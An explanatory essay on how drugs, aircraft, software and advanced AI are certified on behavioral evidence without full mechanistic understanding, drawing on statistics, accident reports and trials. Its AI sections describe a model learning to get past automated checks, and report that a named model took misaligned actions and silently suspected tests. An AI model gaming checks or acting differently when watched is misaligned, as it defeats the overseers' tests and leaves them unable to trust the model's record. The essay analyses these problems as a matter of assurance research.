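# Certifying complex systems without full mechanistic understanding: drugs, aircraft, software and advanced AI

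## What certification requires and how much understanding it assumes

Certification is a formal decision by an authorized body that a product is acceptable for a stated use. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes this decision for medicines and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for aircraft. Software usually reaches a certifier as part of another product, such as an aircraft or a payment card, and an evaluator checks it against a written standard. Patients and passengers depend on these decisions because they cannot examine the product themselves.

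None of these bodies requires a complete explanation of how the product works. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for more than half a century without knowing how it steadies mood. Developers of advanced AI models are in a somewhat similar position, since they cannot explain most of what happens inside the models they release.

Most certification decisions rest on a mixture of mechanistic understanding and behavioral evidence. Mechanistic understanding is knowledge of the internal causes of a system's behavior, good enough to predict that behavior in new conditions. Behavioral evidence comes from what a system does when people test or use it, without reference to its internal workings. An engineer uses mechanistic understanding to calculate a wing's breaking load from its shape and the strength of its metal, and collects behavioral evidence by bending the wing in a rig until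 it snaps. Behavioral assurance here means justified confidence in a system, based mainly on behavioral evidence.

### What each regulator certifies

ISO/IEC 17000, the international standard for the vocabulary of certification, defines certification as "third-party attestation", as quoted in the International Accreditation Forum's *What is certification?* (2021). A third party is somebody other than the supplier or the customer. *Attestation*, a glossary entry from the European data-sharing project Gaia-X, gives the standard's 2020 definition of attestation as a statement, based on a decision, that somebody has demonstrated that specified requirements are fulfilled. A note adds that the statement carries no legal guarantee of its own. A certificate is therefore only as good as the requirements and the demonstration behind it, and industries differ on both.

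A regulator certifies that a medicine's benefits outweigh its harms. The FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biologic Products* interprets "safe" in this way, for the conditions of use on the label. The balance depends on how severe the disease is and how well existing treatments work, so a risk that would rule out a headache pill may be tolerable in a cancer drug. The regulator judges this balance across a population. Some patients will do worse on the drug than they would have without it, and usually nobody can tell in advance which ones. The FDA accepts that some uncertainty is inevitable when it decides, for example about how often rare serious harms occur. The Institute of Medicine's *Ethical and Scientific Issues in Studying the Safety of Approved Drugs* (2012) reports that knowledge of a drug's efficacy is limited at the time of approval, and knowledge of its risks is far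 more limited.

Aviation regulators certify aircraft against something like a maximum failure rate, meaning here the probability of a specified failure per hour of flight. The maximum is extremely low for failures that would destroy the aircraft, and regulators do not raise it in exchange for a more useful airliner.

Software evaluators usually certify that a program conforms to its specification, a written account of what the program must and must not do. This kind of certification comes closest to the wording of the ISO standard, but a program can fully meet its specification and still do harm if the specification's writers left out a case.

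### Degrees of understanding

Lithium treatment was developed largely on behavioral evidence. The psychiatrist John Cade first reported that lithium helped in mania after treating about a dozen patients. Belmaker (2025), in *At 75 Years, Is Lithium the Gold Standard in Bipolar Disorder?*, points out that the uric acid theory that led Cade to try it was completely false. Cardiologists then recommended lithium chloride, which tastes salty, as a substitute for table salt in heart failure, and a wave of fatal poisonings followed. In Denmark, Mogens Schou later used a new technique for measuring lithium in the blood to find a safe range of concentrations by trial, starting with dogs.

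The US approved lithium in 1970, according to the prescribing information in *Lithium Carbonate*. A lithium label in the FDA's archive, revised in December 2018, describes a trial that provides behavioral evidence of the drug's effect. Researchers randomly assigned 81 patients aged 7 to 17 to lithium or a placebo. After eight weeks, scores on a scale of manic symptoms had fallen by 12.9 points on lithium and 7.3 on placebo. Researchers could make this comparison without knowing how lithium works. According to the label, the "mechanism of action of lithium as a mood stabilizing agent is unknown." The 2017 edition of an FDA labeling rule requires such a statement whenever the mechanism is unknown.

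The same label describes how the body gets rid of lithium. The kidneys excrete it, and a diuretic that makes the body lose sodium can slow this process and raise the concentration in the blood. Toxic concentrations start at 1.5 milliequivalents per liter, close to therapeutic ones. Doctors therefore understand the drug well enough to foresee that a diuretic prescribed for high blood pressure may poison a patient who takes lithium, but, as Belmaker notes, they have no laboratory test to predict whether lithium will help that patient.

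For two decades the dominant theory held that lithium works by depleting inositol, a molecule that cells use in signaling. If so, another substance that lowers inositol in the brain should have similar effects. Belmaker's laboratory tried one, ebselen, and reported in 2020 that it did not reproduce lithium's effects in key behavioral models. Belmaker concluded that whether a treatment works and how it works are separate questions.

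General anesthetics are somewhat better understood. *Therapeutic Values of General Anesthetics* traces the search for their mechanism from the success of ether in 1846, through a 1900 theory that they act on lipids (fatty substances), to recent work on ion channels, the pores in the membranes of nerve cells. It is still unclear which of these molecular targets matter most, yet more than 300 million patients a year receive a general anesthetic, according to *Windows to Consciousness*. For SSRI antidepressants, the immediate action is well established. They block the reuptake of serotonin, a chemical messenger between nerve cells. But when discussing how this relieves depression, an FDA official said "We have no clue" at a 2024 meeting covered in the Pink Sheet's *AI And The 'Black Box' Problem*. The official added that understanding in general "is not 0/1", meaning that it comes in degrees.

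Aircraft designers know the physics of nearly every part, but they cannot list every way the parts will behave together. On 17 January 2008, a Boeing 777 from Beijing was 720 feet above the ground on its approach to London Heathrow when its right engine stopped responding to commands for more power. Seven seconds later the left engine lost power too, and the aircraft came down some 330 meters short of the paved runway. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) traced the loss of power to ice in its *Aircraft Accident Report AAR 1/2010* (2010). In its reconstruction, water that occurs naturally in fuel froze inside the fuel system during a long period of low fuel flow. The ice then came loose and clogged the face of the fuel oil heat exchanger, where hot engine oil warms the fuel. The investigators established this for the right engine and thought it the most likely explanation for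 the left, where the recorded data allowed a little doubt.

Research in the 1950s had identified ice formation in fuel systems, according to The Independent's *Ice 'probable cause' of Heathrow crash-landing*, but had missed the scenario in which ice builds up and then releases. The heat exchanger had met every requirement placed on the engine manufacturer at certification. Those requirements did not cover the danger because nobody had recognized it. According to the AAIB's *Interim Report 2*, the investigators knew of no one who had proposed the tests that exposed it.

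The designers had understood too little to foresee the failure, but known physics was enough for engineers to diagnose it afterward. They recreated the blockage and found the conditions under which it formed. At a fuel flow of 6,000 pounds per hour, for example, they could not restrict the flow once the fuel in the main tank was warmer than −15°C. In its 2010 report, the AAIB could then recommend that the American and European regulators review their requirements on sudden releases of ice.

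Reading a computer program's source code does not by itself tell anyone what the program will do in every case. The code does seem to offer more understanding than we have of a drug or an aircraft, since it shows every instruction and the machine follows each one exactly. But there can be far too many cases to test. A program that takes two whole numbers of 64 binary digits each has 2^128 possible inputs, or about 3.4 × 10^38. A machine that tried a billion per second would need roughly 10^22 years, and the universe is about 1.4 × 10^10 years old. Most real programs accept far longer inputs and also keep a memory of earlier ones. Programmers can sometimes reason about all the cases at once, without running them.

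### How an AI model comes about

Each behavior of ordinary software comes from code that a person wrote, even if that person did not intend the behavior. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI developer Anthropic, makes this the main contrast with AI in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He compares making a model to growing a plant, because developers set the conditions but the structure that emerges is hard to predict or explain.

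A language model is a very large mathematical formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers choose the general form of the formula, the data and the training procedure. The weights start at random values, so the first outputs are noise. Training then repeats a short cycle:

1. The model receives a stretch of text and computes a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next.
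2. The training program computes an error, L, which is large if the model gave a low probability to the fragment that really came next.
3. For each weight w, the program works out how a small change would affect the error, and moves the weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. In symbols, w becomes w − η · ∂L/∂w, where η is a small step size.

After a vast number of repetitions, the formula produces fluent text. In later stages, developers score whole answers or completed tasks, and a similar procedure makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Nobody writes a rule for summarizing a contract or turning down a request. Whatever produces these behaviors is spread across the weights. Developers have all the weights on file, but nothing in training makes them understandable, whereas programmers write code so that other people can follow it. The International AI Safety Report of 2026, in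 a passage that Computer Weekly quotes, says that even developers often find it hard to predict how models acquire new capabilities and why they behave as they do.

Amodei's claim that this lack of understanding is "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology" seems too strong, given that doctors used ether and lithium without knowing how they worked. AI models still differ from lithium because the unexplained part is in the product itself. With lithium treatment, it is mostly in the brain, which no drug company designed.

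Researchers do understand some of what goes on inside models, through a field called interpretability. By the time of Amodei's essay, Anthropic's researchers had found over 30 million features in one mid-sized model. A feature is a combination of the model's internal units that corresponds to a recognizable concept. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. The researchers had also traced some short chains of steps. When a user asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a feature for Texas becomes active, and then one for Austin. A year later, Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reported that, according to interpretability tools, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts from behavioral testing without writing so in its working notes.

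It is less clear how much to rely on such readings. A review of the field, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), warns that a wrong or incomplete interpretation could give people false confidence in a model's safety. It adds that the resources needed to interpret models may grow faster than the models' capabilities.

### Inner alignment and the reliance on behavior

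The most important thing developers would like to read from a model's weights is its goals. Inner alignment is the question of whether the goals a model acquires in training match the goals its developers trained it for. A "goal" here is any stable tendency to steer toward some outcome across many situations, whether or not it resembles a human goal.

Suppose developers want working code and reward a model whenever the code it writes passes a set of automatic checks. Training will strengthen a tendency to write working code, but also a tendency to get past the checks by any means, because both lead to the same outputs and the same reward wherever the checks are sound. The two tendencies lead to different outputs when a check has a hole in it, or after release, in work that no check covers. If the model then exploits the hole, it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims, or is willing to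 take actions, that the developers did not intend and would not approve. Developers cannot tell from a good record on the checks which tendency the model has acquired.

An engineer can calculate a beam's maximum load from its dimensions and material, but nobody can yet determine an AI model's goals from its internals. The available tools identify concepts and short chains of steps, while a goal becomes apparent only across many situations. Developers therefore rely on observing the model's behavior. In its 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that it had observed a willingness to take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks. It stated its view of the model's goals only as a belief, writing that it did not believe the model had dangerous coherent goals.

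Amodei acknowledges that this method is weak at detecting deceit, a bit like asking people whether they are terrorists. The answers may be informative, but nobody should rely on them. Anthropic has since reviewed a set of cybersecurity incidents and acknowledged that its audits before release "did not warn us" of misalignment this severe.

FDA officials have faced a smaller version of the problem with the AI models that companies use to develop drugs. At the 2024 meeting that the Pink Sheet covered, the agency's Hussein Ezzeldin said that a model nobody understands would be hard to accept as the only evidence. If other evidence supported the model's findings, he said, it might be "a different discussion". For a model that millions of people will use, that other evidence would have to come largely from tests and experience after release, as much of it does for medicines, aircraft and software.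 When was such behavioral evidence enough in those fields, and do the same conditions hold for advanced AI?

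## Statistical theory: how much a record without failures proves

The simplest behavioral evidence is a count of the trials a system has completed without failing. The same arithmetic shows how low a failure rate such a record supports for pills, flight computers and chatbots.

Let p be the probability that the system fails on any one trial. It passes one trial with probability 1 − p, and if the trials are independent, it passes n in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. To find the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set the probability of that record to 5%:

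(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure is about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, a record without failures would occur less than one time in twenty. The true rate may be far lower than the bound, or zero. For 99% confidence, one in twenty becomes one in a hundred, and the bound rises to about 4.6/n.

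Suppose 3,000 patients take a new drug in trials and none suffers liver failure. The upper bound on the risk is then 1 in 1,000. If a million people later take the drug, about 1,000 cases would still be compatible with the trial record.

It is much harder to test aircraft this way. To support a target of one failure per billion flight hours, testers would need 3 billion hours without a failure, which would take a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying day and night more than 340 years.

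Suppose that a developer runs a million test conversations with an AI model and sees no harmful answer. The bound on the failure rate is then 3 per million. If users have a billion conversations a day with the model, this bound allows up to about 3,000 failures a day. Lowering it to one failure a day would take 3 billion test conversations without a harmful answer, as many as users have with the model in three days.

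### Failure rates too low to test

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli worked through the consequences for software that controls aircraft and reactors. In their model, a program receives K inputs an hour and fails on each with probability p. The probability of at least one failure in t hours is 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt), which for tiny p is almost exactly 1 − e^(−Kpt). This exponential model is memoryless, so a program that has already run for 1,000 hours has the same expected wait until its next failure as it had at the start.

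They took as their requirement a failure probability of 10^−9 for a ten-hour flight. The mean time to failure must then be 10 / −ln(1 − 10^−9), or about 10^10 hours. The expected wait for the first failure gets shorter if several copies run at once:

| Copies on test | Expected time to first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

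Butler and Finelli thought a developer could rarely afford more than ten copies of such an expensive system. The times in the table are also too short, because a test that stops at the first failure does not reliably distinguish a good system from one that fails ten times as often. To keep the risk of rejecting the good system to 5% and the risk of accepting the worse one to about 1%, testers would have to wait for a third failure, which takes 342 years on average even with 10,000 copies.

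In practice, programmers fix each bug as they find it, so the failure rate falls during testing. Reliability growth models fit a curve to this fall and use it to predict the failure rate of the final version. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from an earlier experiment on six programs and found that it still required a long wait. One program failed on 98% of inputs after its first bug was removed, and on less than 0.1% after its sixth. At ten inputs a second, the flight requirement is equivalent to 2.78 × 10^−15 failures per input. If the failure rate kept following the curve, programmers would reach that level after removing 23 bugs. But the 23rd bug would cause a failure only about once in 10^14 inputs, so finding it alone would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs, the wait for the last bug they needed to remove would range from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

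These models have a further problem at any level of reliability. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (2000), Bev Littlewood, a specialist in software reliability at City University in London, points out that the last fix may have introduced a new fault, and that nothing in the earlier record limits how bad that fault could be. The cautious course is to treat the repaired program as a new one and start counting again. Littlewood also gives data that show why debugging slows down. In a set of large IBM products, about a third of the faults were so rare that each would appear about once in 5,000 years.

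### What earlier evidence adds

The calculation so far has used only the test record, but an assessor may also know, for example, that a similar program has run well for years. Bayesian inference can include such knowledge. The assessor starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results.

In 1993 Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini worked out how far a test record goes when the assessor knows almost nothing beforehand. As Littlewood later put the result, a system that has run for t hours without failure has only a 50:50 chance of running another t hours before it fails. The calculation is short if every failure rate λ starts out equally plausible. After t hours without failure, each λ gets a weight proportional to e^(−λt), the probability of that record. Averaging the chance of surviving s more hours over these weights gives

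t / (t + s)

When s equals t, the chance of survival is one half. A 99% chance of surviving a ten-hour flight requires 990 hours of testing without failure. For a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on that flight, testers need about 10^10 hours, the same figure that Butler and Finelli reached by a different method.

Stronger prior evidence can change this a great deal, but few assessors could justify a complete prior distribution. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the few beliefs that the evidence supports, then calculates the worst result across all the priors that fit those beliefs (Salako and Muhammad, 2025, *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*).

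Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a program has no faults, but has no idea how often it would fail if it had any. The program then handles k demands correctly. Let x be the probability that a faulty program would have handled those k demands correctly. The chance that this program will handle k more is (0.9 + 0.1x²) / (0.9 + 0.1x), which is at least about 97% whatever x is. If the assessor is only 50% sure that there are no faults, the worst case is still about 83%, compared with 50% for someone who starts from near ignorance. A single failure, however, would prove that the program has a fault. The guaranteed chance would then drop to zero, because the assessor has stated no belief about how often a faulty program fails.

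Cautious assumptions can also require a much longer record. With a uniform prior, which treats every failure probability as equally likely, 4,602 demands without failure give a 99% chance of handling the next 46 without failure. Salako and Muhammad kept only three coarse facts about that prior and took the worst case consistent with them. The requirement rose to between about 39,000 and 47,000 demands, depending on where they drew the boundaries. With one failure in the record, the requirement was 9,229 demands under the uniform prior and between about 52,000 and 63,000 under the conservative ones.

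The main dispute is over where a belief like "90% sure that there are no faults" could come from. People usually cite a good development process, but Littlewood considers this weak evidence because little is known about how programs developed in a given way later performed. Salako and Muhammad accept that claims of extreme reliability still depend strongly on priors. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) uses prior knowledge because road testing alone would take an infeasible number of miles. Developers of AI models have less prior knowledge to use because they can interpret little of what is inside the model.

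Another option is to release a system in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes such a scheme for driverless cars, in which early deployment is limited enough to contain the risk and each period of safe operation justifies a somewhat stronger prediction of safety.

### Redundant programs and shared mistakes

Engineers often build a reliable system by having several less reliable parts do the same job. In software, separate teams can write three programs from the same specification, and the system uses the majority answer. It fails only if at least two programs fail on the same input. If each program fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, the probability of that is about 3 × (10^−6)², or 3 in a trillion. Testers can often demonstrate a failure rate of one in a million for a single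 program, so redundancy would seem to let them establish the much lower rate for the whole system.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system, which decides from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of an older program that had already been through several million tests.

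Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight programs failed. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have produced about 127 inputs with multiple failures. The observed number was roughly 100 standard deviations higher.

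Many of the programmers made the same mistakes. One task was to check whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of the points is zero or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer left out the 180-degree case. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group wrote a program that shared several faults with the others.

Programs written by people with nothing in common can still fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, and that two programs each fail independently on a tenth of the hard inputs and on no others. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000. If their failures were independent across all inputs, both would fail on one input in a million, but the true figure is one in 10,000, a hundred times higher.

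Butler and Finelli argue that, at very low failure rates, measuring how often the programs fail together and correcting for it is as hard as the original problem. They imagine programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. A hundred years of testing would most likely show no joint failure. An assessor who concluded that the programs were independent would put the system's failure rate at about 3 × 10^−10 per hour, when it is about 10^−7. Experiments cannot confirm independence at extremely low failure rates, although they can refute it at ordinary ones.

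Knight and Leveson's 1986 result came from one small program, and they did not conclude that redundancy is useless. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents from several companies, and its results support theirs. The agents worked from the original specification and produced 48 programs that passed the entry test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, when 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Many had made the same geometric error, using the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. The worst group failed on 419 inputs, compared with 10,469 for the worst single program. Much of the gain came from outvoting that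 one very bad program. Where two members of a group shared the geometric error, voting did not remove it.

### What the arithmetic assumes

Software developers often want to calculate reliability by putting their hours of operation into the formula. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, discuss a client with logs of about 100 million hours without failure for an operating system, far more than the formula requires. They argue that the number generally cannot be used this way because the formula's conditions do not hold. The four most important conditions here are that the system stays fixed, the test inputs come from the operational profile, the trials are independent, and testers can reliably recognize a failure.

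When a system changes, its earlier record can't simply be counted as evidence for the new version. So *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires that tests supporting a reliability claim use the same version of the software. The failure rate must also stay constant over time, which rules out a program that gradually fills its memory.

The operational profile is the mix of inputs and conditions that a system meets in real use, with their frequencies. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the inputs in future use must have the same distribution as those in the record, not just a similar one. For example, some critical software stops doing its normal job when a particular combination of inputs switches it into maintenance mode. The record will usually contain no such episode. If a new customer's equipment sometimes sends that combination, the software will sometimes fail, even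 if every other input matches the record. The surroundings also matter. In one assessment, a developer assured the assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals, but it soon stopped working properly when they switched on a GPS jammer.

The same gap can be large for an AI model. Suppose that one real conversation in 10,000 is of a kind missing from the million test conversations, and that the model always fails on it. It will then fail 100,000 times a day, although the test record seemed to rule out more than 3,000 failures a day. The assumption also does not hold if a system reacts to being tested.

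Trials are not independent if one affects the next or if many are effectively the same trial. Ladkin and Littlewood favor software that returns to a defined starting state after each use, as many reactor protection systems do. Salako and Muhammad report that even small departures from independence can significantly affect the reliability an assessor can claim. If a developer generates a million test conversations from 1,000 scripts, and variants of the same script tend to pass or fail together, the effective number of trials may be closer to 1,000. The bound is then 3 in 1,000, or 3 million failures a day.

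Finally, the 3/n bound assumes that the checker catches every failure. Knight and Leveson could compare every answer with that of a trusted program, but few testers have one. If a checker catches only one failure in ten, a clean record of n trials supports a bound of only 30/n. For the million conversations, the number of failures the record can't rule out rises from 3,000 a day to 30,000. Harmful advice in a long conversation is much harder to catch automatically than a wrong sum, partly because people disagree about what counts as harmful.

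### Rates that tests can demonstrate

Testing can still be practical at moderate failure rates. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that many small programs in military equipment can easily be run through millions of automated tests. About 4.6 million tests without a failure support a failure rate of no more than one in a million at 99% confidence. Some programs are so small that a computer can try every input. For a program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no flags, Ashmore's team had a test system that could run all of the roughly 134 million combinations within 24 hours and check each answer against a formal specification. Ashmore concedes that the approach is much less practical for software that runs continuously, because its reliability is measured in hours of operation and millions of hours of testing are barely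 plausible.

Under Butler and Finelli's formula, if each test takes a tenth of a second, a program that receives one input a day in service can be shown to meet their flight requirement after an expected 1.32 years of testing. A program that receives one input a month needs 16 days. Butler and Finelli set aside systems with such infrequent inputs because a flight control computer handles at least ten inputs a second.

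Reactor protection software is closer to the slow end, since it acts only when something goes wrong. Littlewood describes Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England whose primary protection system ran on 100,000 lines of code. The original requirement was at most one failure in 10,000 demands. At licensing, experts reviewed the evidence, which included extensive testing and analysis of the code, and agreed that it supported one in 1,000 but not one in 10,000. The tests had not been statistically representative of real demands. A reassessment of the whole plant's safety showed that one in 1,000 was enough. Demonstrating one in 1,000 at 99% confidence by testing alone takes about 4,600 demands without failure, and demonstrating one in 10,000 takes about 46,000. Researchers carried out statistical testing on that scale after licensing.

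The station also had a much simpler, hard-wired backup. Littlewood uses this design to show how two modest claims might support a strong one. Suppose that the primary system fails on one demand in 10,000, and that there is a 1% chance that the backup has any design fault. If the primary system's failures are independent of whether the backup has a fault, the probability that both systems fail on a demand is at most one in a million. This assumption is easier to defend than independence between the failures of two complex programs, because an input that is hard for the primary system has no bearing on whether the backup is free of faults. The argument helps only if the backup is simple enough to check completely.

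Littlewood also distinguishes a system's actual reliability from the reliability that anyone can demonstrate before release. Recent civil aircraft had proved about as safe in service as their makers had claimed, although no test could have established those claims beforehand. Their engineers had evidently judged well from other evidence, but equally competent engineers misjudged the Ariane 5 rocket, which was lost on its first flight in 1996.

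## Randomized trials and the approval of drugs whose action is unknown

Drug regulators need to know whether patients do better on a drug than they would have without it. They seldom need evidence of failure rates as low as one in a billion, but counting the patients who recover on the drug does not show that it helped, because some would have recovered anyway.

Comparing people who take a drug with people who do not can also mislead. In 1987 researchers reported on 2,656 women who took estrogen as hormone replacement therapy and 3,437 who did not. Death rates seemed lower among the women on estrogen for every cause except cancer. Estrogen also appeared to lower blood fats and widen blood vessels, which could explain the benefit to the heart, and doctors prescribed it widely. In 2002 a randomized trial found more heart disease, strokes and breast cancer among the women on hormones. The earlier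 researchers had noticed that women who did not take hormones were also more likely to be murdered (Howick, 2011, *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning*). Hormones could not explain that difference, so the two groups must have differed in other ways.

### How a trial isolates a drug's effect

In a randomized trial, chance decides who gets the drug. Let Y1 be a patient's outcome on the drug, with 1 for death and 0 for survival, and let Y0 be the same patient's outcome without it. Nobody can observe both. But a coin flip has no connection with how ill, rich or careful a patient is. The death rate among patients who get the drug therefore estimates the average of Y1 for everyone in the trial, and the death rate in the other group estimates the average of Y0. The difference estimates the drug's average effect:

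average effect = average of Y1 − average of Y0

*More on Randomized Control Trials* quotes the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, who calls this method "neat" because researchers can reach a causal conclusion without knowing what the confounders are. A confounder is anything linked to both the treatment and the outcome, such as wealth in the hormone studies.

Chance balances the groups only on average, however, so a single small trial can still be lopsided. *Psychedelic-assisted therapy as a complex intervention* repeats this warning from Cartwright and the economist Angus Deaton. Suppose that 10 of 20 patients are severely ill and researchers randomly assign 10 of the 20 to the drug. The severe cases will split 7 to 3 or worse between the two groups about 18% of the time. With 2,000 patients, a split that uneven practically never happens.

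Blinding keeps the groups in a trial alike after random assignment has made them alike at the start. The comparison group gets a placebo that looks like the drug, and neither the patients nor the staff know who is taking which. Otherwise, doctors might give one group extra care or interpret its borderline scans more favorably. The drug itself doesn't need blinding because it acts the same way whether or not anyone is studying it, but testers cannot assume this of an AI model.

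Researchers also name the main outcome before they see any results. Someone who compares two identical groups on 20 unrelated outcomes, with a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of at least one false alarm.

Williamson (2019), in *Establishing causal claims in medicine*, lists the possible explanations of a correlation between a treatment and an outcome, including confounding, unequal care, unequal measurement, coincidence and a search through many outcomes. A large, well-run randomized trial makes each of these unlikely. The outcome cannot have caused the treatment either, because the treatment was assigned at random beforehand. The remaining explanation is that the drug caused the difference, and reaching this conclusion doesn't require knowing how the drug works.

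Companies usually work up to such a trial in phases. In phase 1, a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, take the drug so that researchers can find a tolerable dose and learn how the body absorbs and clears it. In 2006, the antibody TGN1412 made six volunteers gravely ill at this stage. In phase 2, up to a few hundred patients with the disease take the drug, which gives a first idea of whether it works and at what dose. These trials are often too small or too short to measure effects on deaths or strokes, so researchers may measure a surrogate outcome such as blood pressure instead. Phase 3 usually involves hundreds to thousands of patients and provides most of the evidence for approval. Most drugs that enter human testing fail, as the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work* points out.

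### The legal standard since 1962

Until 1962, American law required companies to show only that a new drug was safe. Congress then added a requirement of "substantial evidence" that the drug works. The statute defines this as evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" from which qualified experts could fairly and responsibly conclude that the drug will have the effect its label claims. The definition does not mention the drug's mechanism. The FDA approves drugs whose mechanism is unknown, and its rules require their labels to say so.

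The FDA's regulation on adequate and well-controlled studies requires a valid comparison, fair assignment of patients, precautions against bias and a reliable measure of the outcome. It does not always require randomization. Researchers may compare treated patients with earlier, untreated patients if the disease has a high and predictable death rate, or if the drug's effect is self-evident. The regulation gives general anesthetics as an example of the latter, because researchers can see without a placebo group that a patient is unconscious.

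For more than half a century, according to the news site Eyewire, the FDA typically took "substantial evidence" to mean two positive trials, to guard against a single lucky result.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

After a heart attack, the damaged heart often produces extra beats, in which the main pumping chamber contracts before it has filled. In the 1980s cardiologists knew that patients with many extra beats were more likely to die suddenly, and that such beats can turn into fibrillation, disordered electrical activity that stops the heart from pumping. They therefore expected a drug that suppressed the extra beats to save lives.

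Encainide and flecainide suppressed irregular heartbeats well. The FDA had approved both drugs for life-threatening rhythm disorders and for milder ones that caused symptoms, but doctors also prescribed them for extra beats that seemed harmless. *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989) reports that, by April 1989, the manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one of the two drugs.

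The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute sponsored the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) to find out whether the drugs reduced deaths. Its patients had survived a heart attack and had extra beats but few or no symptoms. According to Veeva's database of trials, from June 1987 doctors at 27 centers first gave patients a drug openly to find those who responded to it. They then randomly assigned only the responders, 1,455 of them to encainide, flecainide or a placebo, and neither doctors nor patients knew who got which. CAST was an unusually direct test of the theory because the drugs had already suppressed these patients' extra beats.

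An independent board reviewed the results on 11 April 1989, and the investigators stopped giving both drugs that month. The table shows deaths at that point and in the final analysis reported by Journal Watch (1991).

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths at the April 1989 review | 56 of 730 (7.7%) | 22 of 725 (3.0%) |
| Deaths in the final analysis | 63 of 755 (8.3%) | 26 of 743 (3.5%) |
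| Deaths from arrhythmia in the final analysis | 43 | 16 |

Patients had taken the drugs for ten months on average. At the rates in the April review, for about every 22 patients treated, the drugs killed one who would otherwise have survived that period. If the drugs had made no difference, a gap this large would have occurred by chance in only about one in 10,000 trials. The investigators continued testing a third drug, moricizine, but later stopped that too. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients taking it died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 not taking it.

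Doctors could hardly have noticed this in their own practice. In ten months, a doctor with 20 such patients would expect between one and two deaths with the drugs and about 0.6 without them. Some people who have had heart attacks die even without the drugs, so each death would have seemed to be caused by the disease.

The theory was partly right. Extra beats are associated with a higher risk of death, and the drugs suppressed them. But cardiologists had not established that removing the beats would remove the risk, and they did not know what else the drugs did to a damaged heart. Even after the final analysis, the investigators could not explain the extra deaths. In this case partial understanding was worse than none, because doctors with no theory would have had little reason to give these drugs to people without symptoms.

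The number of deaths is less certain. Howick cites an estimate that antiarrhythmic drugs killed more people each year than died in action in the whole Vietnam War, which looks far too high for the two CAST drugs alone. Some 47,000 Americans were killed in action. If all 200,000 users had faced the same extra risk as the trial's patients, the drugs would have killed about 11,000 people a year, and many users had different conditions from those patients. The estimate must include deaths from other antiarrhythmics or rest on looser assumptions.

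### What a trial leaves open

Volunteers for a trial are not a random sample of future patients. Researchers enroll people who come to the clinic and meet the entry criteria, and they often exclude those who are very old, pregnant or ill with something else. *The Applicability of N* cites estimates that clinical trials involve less than 10% of the people who have the condition being studied.

Cartwright (2011), in *A philosopher's view of the long road from RCTs to effectiveness*, argues that trials do not justify predictions about ordinary practice without strong further assumptions. *Causal inference and random trials* (2013) sets out the argument she thinks is needed, which for a drug goes roughly like this:

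1. The drug works there, among the trial's patients.
2. The same causal principle governs the outcome here, among the patients to be treated.
3. At least some people here have the support factors, meaning the other conditions that the drug needs in order to work.
4. Therefore the drug works here, for at least some people.

A trial supports only the claim about its own patients. The drug may work less well in people who lack a support factor, meaning another condition the drug needs to have its effect. Codeine, for example, relieves pain largely because a liver enzyme converts it to morphine, and some people inherit a version of the enzyme that barely works. A trial in a population where nearly everyone has the working enzyme would poorly predict codeine's effect in them. Researchers who understand the mechanism can identify these people with a genetic test.

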